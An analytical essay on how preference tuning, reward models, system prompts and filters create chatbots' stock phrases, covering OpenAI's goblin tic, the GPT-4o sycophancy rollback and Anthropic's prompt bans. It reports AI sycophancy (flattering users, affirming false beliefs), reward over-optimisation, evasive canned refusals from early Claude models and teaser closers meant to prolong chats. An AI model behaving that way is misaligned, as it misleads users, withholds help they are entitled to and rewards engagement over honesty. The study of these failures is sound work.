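The last column is 1.6 to 2.1 times the first, the gain that Zhang and colleagues report. But just asking for five answers accounts for 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. People who compared pairs of outputs also found the last method the most varied, clearly for poems and stories and narrowly for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), by another team, found no advantage for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt over a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage with GPT-4o, compared with 77.6% for the original prompt. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

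These results support the idea that a tuned model can still produce many answers that it rarely gives. They are a weak test of typicality bias, because the same improvement would be possible if the collapse had any other cause. A model that writes five jokes in a row also has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, which explains part of the gain without any assumption about raters.

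The method would probably do little about openers, because all five jokes arrive in one answer, which can begin with "Here are five jokes" every time. One hint that it might help with closings comes from a test in which models played people being asked to donate to charity. *Verbalized Sampling* reports fewer repetitive fillers there, such as pleasantries at the end of the conversation, though this was an impression from reading examples rather than a count.

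### Rewarding rare answers

A developer can also change which answers the training favours. Ordinary DPO trains a model to prefer the highest-reward answer over the lowest-reward one among several answers to a prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues instead set one threshold for good answers and another for bad ones, then trained the model to prefer the rarest good answer over the most common bad one, using the same loss. In the task with invented people, where all valid answers had equal rewards, they chose both the preferred and the rejected answer from the valid ones.

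This increased the variety of names, cities and occupations by up to 45.6% over DPO and up to 30% over the model before tuning. In story writing, the reported increase in diversity was 74.6%, with quality similar to the standard methods. The loss stayed the same and only the selection of pairs changed, so the experiment is decent evidence that preference data can cause or remove much of the narrowing.

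Other methods change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of a good answer in proportion to how unlikely it was in the reference model, so that all good answers have the same target probability. In the notation above, the exponent on $p_{\text{ref}}$ drops to zero among those answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method by Slocum and colleagues that splits the KL penalty in two, so a developer can control variety and closeness to the reference model separately.

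None of these methods targets repetition across prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues measure how rare an answer is relative to other answers to the same prompt. If all of those answers start with "Great question", the phrase doesn't make any of them rarer than the others, so training gets no signal to drop it. One of their rarity measures counts how often words occur, and a developer could adapt it to count opening sentences across a large batch of answers to different prompts.

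### Prompting or retraining

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot restore the lost diversity just by changing how a model is run. They tested switching off the visible reasoning of Olmo 3's Think models. Diversity stayed about the same on nearly all tasks, while accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on those with checkable answers. The largest exception was story writing, where diversity rose by 0.046, a small part of the 0.34 lost. This is good evidence that the narrowing comes from the trained model rather than the reasoning format, but only weak evidence about the effect of prompts that ask for something different.

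In reply to Jiang and colleagues' call for solutions in training, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 commercial models. One asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and another told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. With 12 topics and 50 answers per model, every rewording increased the measured variety in most comparisons. The poet prompt had the strongest effect. It raised one measure, the effective number of directions in which the embeddings vary, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model. It also produced the shortest answers, so greater length can't explain the increase.

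The poet prompt raised the effective number of distinct ideas per topic only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that Schaeffer and colleagues found could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

The two findings are compatible. For a given question, the trained model concentrates probability on a few answers, and turning off the reasoning doesn't spread it more widely. Rewording the question changes the input, so the probabilities may be more spread out or favour other answers. The claim that nothing short of retraining helps is too strong, since rewording the question and asking for five answers both raised measured variety. How much useful variety they recover is less clear.

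The formula suggests a limit to how much prompting can reduce the use of stock openers. Suppose a user forbids an opener that appears in 51% of answers, and the model redistributes that opener's probability over the others in their existing proportions. An opener that used to start 20% of answers would then start 41% of them, whatever the question.

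## How a rewarded style spreads to unrelated answers

A mild preference for an opener can make it appear in most answers, provided the preference holds for nearly every question. Several studies have measured which features of an answer attract such a preference. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one habit, ChatGPT's use of goblins in metaphors, and how it spread to answers where nobody had rewarded it.

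### Which habits score well

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions in a pair were rewrites, most side effects of rewriting should cancel out. Their example of agreement starts with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which is close to a stock opener. Four reward models scored the pairs, three chatbots judged them, and for each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs.

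The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but most voters did in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with most voters in 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

The training data may partly explain this. All four reward models learned from the same public collection of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these and found that when only one of two answers had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. A reward model can learn such an imbalance as a shortcut and apply it where it doesn't belong. In the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's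 choices.

The results for flattery were different. People were about evenly split between the agreeable version and the neutral one, and the reward models chose similarly. But the three chatbots (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with a chatbot may therefore reward flattery more than people would.

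The even split doesn't prove that people are indifferent to praise. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the study could easily miss a 55% preference. A preference of that size corresponds to a bonus of 0.2, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would still raise an opener's share of answers from 5% to 28%.

The voters were also reading praise addressed to someone else. Wu and colleagues summarise experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated the participants made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. Praise may well earn a higher rating from the person who receives it than from a paid rater.

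### From raters' taste to the reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference tuning makes a chatbot agree more often with users' false beliefs. Their main result applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, including an opener. Agreement is distinct from a framing sentence, since a chatbot can open with "Great question" and then correct the user, or endorse a mistake without any stock phrase.

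Let $q$ be the opener's share of answers before tuning and $q^*$ its share at the optimum. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers with the opener, $m_0$ the same average over those without it, and $Z$ the average over all of them. Then

$$q^* - q = \frac{q\,(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The opener becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because the reward is in an exponent, the best answers have a disproportionate effect on these averages. Suppose all answers without the opener have a reward of 0, while nine in ten answers with it have a reward of −0.1 and one in ten has a reward of 0.5. Answers with the opener then average −0.04, slightly worse than those without it. Yet the opener rises from 5% of answers to 44% at $\beta = 0.1$, though it falls to 4.9% at $\beta = 1$. So an opener can spread because it appears in a few excellent answers,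 even if it adds nothing to them.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the reward favour agreement, and the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer matters more than how often it wins. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction even though agreement usually wins.

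Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using prompts that paired a factual question with a user's wrong answer or unfounded doubt. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

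Training rewards agreement on some prompts and penalizes it on others, which limits how far agreement can spread. It might reward "Great question" more consistently, since a rater who likes the phrase after one question will probably like it after another.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. They haven't tested this, but it would fit the difference between the even split among Bharadwaj and colleagues' voters and the preferences of Cheng and colleagues' participants. The thumbs-up button in a chat application collects this kind of rating.

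### "You are valid, valued, and cared for"

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, based on a limited number of comparisons. Early in training, answers with higher scores also tend to be better. If training continues too long, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, because the chatbot has learned to produce whatever the reward model overrates. This is called over-optimisation.

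In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report a case that involves framing sentences. People compared answers for helpfulness, and a language model compared them for harmlessness, guided by written principles. Under one principle, the model chose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers trained a reward model on both kinds of comparison and used it to tune a chatbot.

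Training the chatbot for too long could make it overly harsh, or make it add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The chatbot firmly rejects the idea, then tells the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are," and closes by offering to listen.

The chatbot repeated this closing sentence across different prompts, although Bai and colleagues do not count how often. The sentence would suit a user in distress, and a polite and friendly person might say it. If the reward model scored such reassurance highly after any hostile prompt, training would have encouraged the chatbot to include it every time. That explanation fits the example, but the researchers did not test it.

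They tried several remedies and judged the results by reading answers. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and drew a principle at random from a set of 16 for each comparison. They also limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, because a judge that reasoned in writing before choosing nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%. A label of 99% trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 between the two answers' scores, and a label of 60% reduces that gap to 0.4. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.4 still multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by more than 50, so the limit only reduces the pressure.

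The same paper suggests how instructions to raters can produce a stock sentence. Anthropic's earlier chatbots often replied to sensitive questions with canned lines like "I can't answer that". The company had asked its raters to choose the more harmless of two answers, and few answers are more harmless than a refusal. Bai and colleagues think this instruction probably led the reward model to favour evasive answers, though they mention another feature of the data collection that may have contributed.

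### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

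A new signal can reverse the effect of an old one if it has enough weight. In an invented example, a flattering opener lowers an answer's score by 0.2 on the main signal and raises it by 0.3 on the thumbs signal. With weights of 80% and 20%, the opener lowers the combined score by 0.10, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its frequency falls from 5% of answers to about 2%. If the weights are equal and the scores on each signal stay the same, the opener raises the combined score by 0.05, and its frequency rises from 5% to about 8%.

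Most of OpenAI's checks before the release looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not yet have a specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward.

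OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI also gives no phrase counts, so the episode is evidence about a general shift in tone, and it is unknown whether that shift included stock openers.

Wu and colleagues describe a more controlled case, in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, intending to change only their tone. On consequential tasks, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness.

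### Goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with them, and OpenAI searched its answers for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that a safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers and asked colleagues to include both words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look very alarming at the time. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

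These figures measure repetition across answers to many kinds of questions, but they count single words used in metaphors, not opening or closing sentences.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* mentions users who saw "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the word was concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore higher than elsewhere by a factor of

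$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

A playful system prompt might bring out goblins by itself, so this concentration doesn't show that training was responsible. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the playful Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures, which OpenAI had not intended.

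The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not show how much higher the scores were or how many individual answers benefited. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the rest of the answer, since an answer that calls an oven a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could use Bharadwaj and colleagues' method to test the word alone, replacing "goblin" with "nuisance", leaving everything else unchanged and checking whether the score drops.

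Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post does not say whether people or software scored the answers for the Nerdy personality. We therefore can't tell whether the preference began with a rater's sense of humour.

### Outside the Nerdy personality

OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading to answers without it, OpenAI tracked creature words in both kinds of answers during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

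The simplified model from supervised fine-tuning helps explain this. Let the score for "goblin" be $b + w_{\text{Nerdy}}$ when the Nerdy prompt is present and $b$ when it isn't. If training raised only $w_{\text{Nerdy}}$, answers without the prompt would stay the same. If it raised only $b$, the odds of the word would rise by the same factor everywhere. Suppose that factor is 3, and the word's probability at some point in an answer is 1% with the prompt and 0.01% without it. The probabilities become 2.9% and 0.03%, so both roughly triple. We would therefore expect a nearly equal relative rise if most of the change was in $b$, which all answers share.

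Equal relative increases can differ greatly in absolute size. In this example, the word's frequency rises by almost two percentage points with the prompt and only 0.02 points without it. OpenAI published relative changes but no absolute rates, so its figures don't show how often an ordinary user would have seen a goblin mentioned.

The habit also grew very unevenly in actual use. PC Gamer compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 and gave these changes in goblin mentions for some of the personalities:

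| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

If the change had been entirely in the shared part, these rises should have been similar. But the figures compare two releases in everyday use, while OpenAI's tracking followed answers within training, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. The personalities have different system prompts, and a prompt that asks for brief, businesslike answers leaves little room for metaphors. Training probably made the word more likely in general, and the system prompt then strongly influenced how often it appeared.

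### The feedback loop

Transfer within one training run would not explain why the goblins kept multiplying from one model to the next. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for SFT.
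5. The model learns from these examples to produce the word even more readily.

Once the answers become SFT examples, the habit no longer depends on the original reward. If the examples leave out the Nerdy system prompt, a model would also learn to use the word after ordinary questions. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the prompt from the examples.

The loop can also get around the KL penalty. If the next model learns from the previous one's answers, its reference model already has the habit, and the penalty now protects it. Take an opener with a bonus of 0.1, which corresponds to a preference of only 52.5%. At $\beta = 0.1$, each round of preference tuning multiplies its odds by about 2.7. If every new model starts by matching the last one's answers, the opener's share grows as follows:

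| Rounds of tuning | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 5 | 60% |

If the original reference model were kept throughout, the share would stay at about 3% no matter how many rounds followed. In practice, developers mix in other examples at each stage, which would slow the growth.

GPT-5.5 inherited the habit because its training began before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI searched that model's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

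Two changes in production help separate the system prompt's effect from that of training. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking used fewer creature words, which suggests that the system prompt had caused many of them. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. That increase must have another source, probably the SFT examples.

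OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data for creature words. It was too late to do either for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction against such words to Codex. A model trained on the filtered data would be a good test of the explanation. If its answers no longer mentioned creatures but kept other playful language, the case for the loop would be much stronger. OpenAI reports no such result in its post.

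### Outside evidence, and the step from words to sentences

Independent evidence supports OpenAI's report that creature words increased, but nobody outside the company can examine the rewards or the training examples. Before OpenAI published its account, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quoted a statement from Arena, a service on which people compare chatbots. Arena had seen creature words increase in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them.

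The same post describes about an hour spent trying to get several GPT models to mention goblins, with ten runs for each prompt. GPT-5.5 never mentioned them when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post presents this as evidence against an explanation based on preference tuning, but ten runs are far too few to support that conclusion. Even if 26% of such answers mentioned goblins, ten runs would miss them all about one time in 20. If 1% did, ten runs would miss them about nine times in 10. The prompts were also short and direct, while the tic occurred mostly in metaphors.

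OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why the model first used the word "goblin". A reward can only favour a word that already appears in some answers. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed mentions of creatures for at least a year, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Programmers have long blamed gremlins for unexplained faults, so the base model probably had some tendency to use such words when writing in the style of a witty engineer.

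Stock openers and closers may spread in the same way, but this is an inference, because OpenAI studied words and has not published a similar investigation of a sentence such as "Great question". The mechanism doesn't depend on the length of the phrase. A reward for a friendly style could favour answers that happen to begin with praise, the praise could carry over to answers without that reward, and SFT could pass it on to the next model. An opener might spread more easily than a metaphor, because every answer has a beginning but few need a metaphor. But raters may reward a polite opener directly in many kinds of conversation, in which case it would become common everywhere without any transfer.

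A developer could tell these apart by repeating OpenAI's test with openers. The developer would reward a friendly style under only one system prompt and record the first sentence of answers with and without that prompt as training proceeds. Researchers could do the same with an open model.

Goblins were easy to catch because they looked out of place. An employee noticed them after seeing only a few, and a simple word search then found them in the training data. A closing like "Let me know if you have any questions" looks normal in any single example, so it could go through the same loop several times before anyone thought to count it.

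## How developers add or remove wording on purpose

OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5's training, so it wrote an instruction against them. A developer can change a chatbot's wording through the training data, the system prompt, a filter outside the model or the product around it, and each method usually leaves different evidence.

| Route | What the developer changes | Usual trace |
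|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | The examples and ratings used in training | Wording varies a little and appears in every product that uses the model |
| System prompt | Text that the model reads before the user's message | Can start or stop overnight, and only in products with that prompt |
| Output filter | Software that checks questions or answers | The same message word for word, sometimes in place of a half-written answer |
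| Product feature | Buttons and settings around the answer | Text outside the answer, which goes away with the setting |

All of these traces have exceptions, and some are common enough to mislead.

### Rules that become training data

A behaviour specification is a document that sets out how a developer's models should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The document affects a model only after the developer turns it into SFT examples or preference judgments, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiments. The developer doesn't need to show the finished model the rules, because training has already changed the probabilities of the words it produces.

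Simon Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, quotes an essay in which Anthropic argued against training a model to say that it has no opinions on political or moral questions, because this would make the model seem more objective than it is. If the company had decided otherwise, the same disclaimer might have appeared in answers on thousands of subjects, and users would have had no way of knowing that somebody had chosen it.

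Specifications, like the guidelines for people who write example answers, mostly describe behaviour and leave the wording open. A published rule can therefore lead to a stock sentence that nobody at the company wanted.

### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat apps in August 2024, starting with versions dated 12 July (Willison, 2024). The prompts show how the company has dealt with framing sentences and stock phrases since then, and the table gives a selection. The 2024 entry comes from Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, the May 2025 entry from Willison, and the later ones from Anthropic, including its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

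| Date | Models | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claude 3 generation | Do not begin with "certainly"; avoid fillers such as "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!" |
| May 2025 | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Never begin by calling a question, idea or observation good, great or fascinating, or by using any other positive adjective |
| Autumn 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | No ban on opening with praise |
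| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" |
| October 2026 | Opus 5 | Also avoid "worth noting", "honest caveat" and "not X, but Y"; generally do not repeat the user's message back |

Some system prompts also address closings. *What is the Claude system message Anthropic uses?*, a forum post with an unofficial copy of an older prompt, includes a line saying that Claude doesn't always end its responses with a question.

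Willison compares these prompts to warning signs, which usually mean that somebody once did the thing they forbid. He suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model did before the developer told it to stop. On this reading, Claude's prompt contained "Certainly!" because Claude was already using it too often, so the prompt did not cause the habit.

This is a good rule of thumb, since a developer has little reason to forbid an opener that its model never uses. But a ban could also be a precaution. Willison connects the ban on praise with the trouble over ChatGPT's flattery a few weeks earlier, so Anthropic may have been reacting to that as well as to its own model's habits.

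The removal of a ban is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have trained the praise out of Sonnet 4.5, or it may have decided that the line wasn't worth the space. Willison tested two other instructions that Anthropic dropped between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. One made the model count letters step by step, and Claude Sonnet 4 could now count the Rs in "strawberry" without it. The other made the model check familiar riddles for changed details, and Sonnet 4 still got his altered riddle wrong, even after he put the hint back. So a deleted instruction doesn't necessarily mean that the problem has gone away.

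If a developer uses answers written under the ban as SFT examples and leaves out the prompt, the next model learns to skip the praise without any instruction, and the ban is no longer needed. This would be the goblin loop in reverse. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that this happened here.

The two Opus 5 prompts are useful to compare because they apply to the same named model. Between 24 July and 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a paragraph against mannered writing, presumably after seeing how people reacted to the released model. The July version already banned "honestly", and the October version also banned "honest caveat". The old habit could have returned in a slightly different form, although the model may have used that phrase from the start.

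### Where the prompt applies

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts affect the website and mobile apps but not the API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models. If a prompt is suppressing a habit, the habit should be more common through the API than in the app, though several things complicate that comparison.

- The published prompt is incomplete. Willison found that it left out the instructions for Claude's tools, which in a leaked copy included 6,471 tokens about web search alone.
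- Anthropic can add text later. Its 2025 prompts mention reminders that the company attaches to the user's message in long conversations, because instructions at the beginning may lose their hold. A banned opener could presumably come back for the same reason.
- An API can have a hidden prompt of its own. Willison (2025) came across one in August 2025 while using GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, and complained that he couldn't see exactly what was in it.
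- The app and the API may use different models under one name. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, with more direct answers and tighter formatting. van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that Codex kept the old version and that OpenAI announced no matching change to the API.

The August update is the hardest of these to interpret. If a phrase is rarer in ChatGPT than in the API, the cause could be the prompt or the tuning of the chat version, and we can't tell which from the model's name. The published OpenAI figures that van Weelie reports don't help either, because they measure factual errors, not style.

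### Instructions that add wording

Most of the style instructions described so far remove something, but system prompts can also create framing sentences. Several lines in the Opus 5 prompt do so:

- For legal and financial questions, Claude should note that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser.
- When someone asks for the best case for a political position, Claude should end by presenting opposing views or disputes about the facts.
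- After a purely factual question about suicide, Claude should note at the end that the topic is sensitive and offer to help find support.

Anthropic's published prompt specifies what these closing sentences should do and leaves the wording to the model. Answers to different questions on the same topic would then have closers that serve the same purpose but share only some of their wording. Training can produce the same pattern, so without the published prompt these endings would look like a trained habit.

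An instruction had a much wider effect in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its policy, and promised to publish its prompts, require a review of any change to them and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

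The company is the only source for this account, but it fits what users saw. The subject suddenly appeared in answers to unrelated questions and was gone within a day or so, whereas habits from training usually appear with a new model and last until the next one.

Willison writes that models tend to bring up whatever is in their system prompts, because a long prompt can easily outweigh a user's short message. This is how an instruction about one political subject can affect an answer about baseball. The Claude 4 prompt contained a note on the result of the 2024 US election, and Anthropic added that Claude shouldn't mention it unless it was relevant.

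OpenAI attached a similar condition to its instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the line, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Users found the line before OpenAI had explained it. Engadget reproduces a post by Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that companies keep system prompts short, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the model's habit had led to the instruction.

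OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin line deleted, so anyone can run the same model with and without the instruction. Developers rarely offer this. OpenAI did not report how many creature words appeared in each case, so it is unclear how much effect the line had.

### Filters and fixed messages

In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped partway through answers when it was about to write certain people's names, including David Mayer. Users instead saw a message that it was unable to produce a response. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the company fixed the error.

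DeepSeek's app did something similar in early 2025. Users saw it start to answer questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The app then replaced the text with a stock apology saying the matter was beyond its current scope.

Identical wording is only moderate evidence of a filter, because top-p sampling can also produce it. Text that disappears from the user's screen is much stronger evidence. A model can only add tokens to the end of its answer, so other software must have removed the text.

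A filter can also change the wording without inserting a fixed message. According to the Opus 5 prompt, software detects queries to Claude Fable 5 and its successors on certain risky topics and sends them to Opus 5 instead. When Anthropic introduced this system, it said that less than 5% of sessions were affected on average. The user still gets an ordinary answer, but from a model that may use different openers and closers. Someone who counted Fable's openers without noticing the switch would include some of Opus 5's, especially on the topics the filter covers.

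### Closing offers and suggested follow-ups

Some chat applications show suggested questions as buttons under the answer, and the application can generate these separately from the answer. This may be why switching off ChatGPT's follow-up suggestions had no effect on its closing questions in one user's trial in August 2025. If the setting controlled only the buttons, the closing questions must have come from the model's training or from an instruction.

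People disagree about whether OpenAI wanted such closers. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, OpenAI promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Data Phoenix lists "you're not broken" among the reassurances that the new model was supposed to drop. Complaints about teasing offers began within days.

OpenAI changed the model again in the middle of the month with an update that "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", according to its release note, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026). The company's examples included "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…".

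TechRadar's writer sees these phrases as clickbait designed to keep people talking as long as possible. In its note, OpenAI treats them as a matter of tone and doesn't explain where they came from.

The critics have a point about the form of these closers. If ChatGPT can name the common mistake that ruins acoustic ceilings, a helpful answer would name it. Withholding it makes sense mainly as a way to get the user to send another message. But OpenAI acted against the phrases about two weeks after the release, which would be odd if it had planned them and they were working. Alternatively, the backlash may have come to outweigh the benefit of the extra messages.

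Training can reward closers even if no one asked for them, though people in the dispute tend to assume that someone did. If people give a thumbs-up more often in lively conversations, or if a reward model gives higher scores to answers that offer more, teasers could spread the same way the goblins did. The effort to remove "dead ends" may also have helped, since an answer that closes with an offer never looks like a dead end. This is speculation, because OpenAI may have used the phrase to mean refusals. Settling the question would require seeing the rewards used for GPT-5.3 Instant, particularly whether any of them rose with the length of a conversation.

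Nobody has published a count of closing lines from before and after the update. TechRadar's writer noticed a difference within a day, but this was one person's impression, and he had been hoping for the change.

OpenAI has been more open about its reasons with a later model, GPT-6 Astra. *Using GPT-6*, its guide for developers, says the company designed the model to be a better collaborator, which makes it more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result. The guide also says this can make the model stop too early, and supplies an instruction developers can add to tell it not to settle for acknowledging that it can do a task, proposing a plan or offering to continue. Here a deliberate design choice did produce more questions and offers, for a stated reason other than engagement. Unlike teasers, which follow a finished answer, these questions and offers interrupt unfinished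 work.

In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic addresses the critics' concern by telling Claude not to ask users to stay or try to get another message from them when they show that they are ready to end a conversation. By Willison's reasoning, Anthropic probably would not have included this instruction if its models had never tried to prolong conversations.

### Lists of forbidden phrases

The same OpenAI guide says that Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". Developers rarely acknowledge that a current model repeats itself across prompts, though the guide gives no figures. To reduce the repetition, OpenAI suggests a prompt that lists things to avoid. Several are closers, such as "Bottom Line:", "In short:" and "The simplest mental model is:". Others can occur anywhere in an answer, including "delve", "importantly" and "This isn't about X. It's about Y."

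This list and Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 both forbid "genuinely", "worth noting" and contrasts of the "not X, but Y" type. The two competing companies' models may share these habits, or the companies may both be responding to users who have come to see these phrases as signs of AI writing.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of ban in *Antislop*, though not the kind OpenAI suggests. They generated 2,000 stories from each model and looked for words and phrases far more common than in human writing. In the stories of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. The repetition occurs across prompts, but within the stories, and the study did not examine opening or closing sentences separately.

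The simplest way to ban a phrase is to set the probability of its first token to zero. This also blocks the many harmless phrases that start with the same token. A ban on "Great question", for example, would make it impossible to write "Great Britain". With 8,000 banned patterns, this method reduced Gemma's score for writing quality from 68 out of 100 to 28.

Paech and colleagues therefore built a sampler that waits until a complete banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the token where the phrase began, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

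$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete ban). A further rule, min-p, removes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the banned list. At $s = 0.2$, its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about a twentieth of that. With the fraction set at a tenth, min-p removes "mural", so the essay can still be about tapestries.

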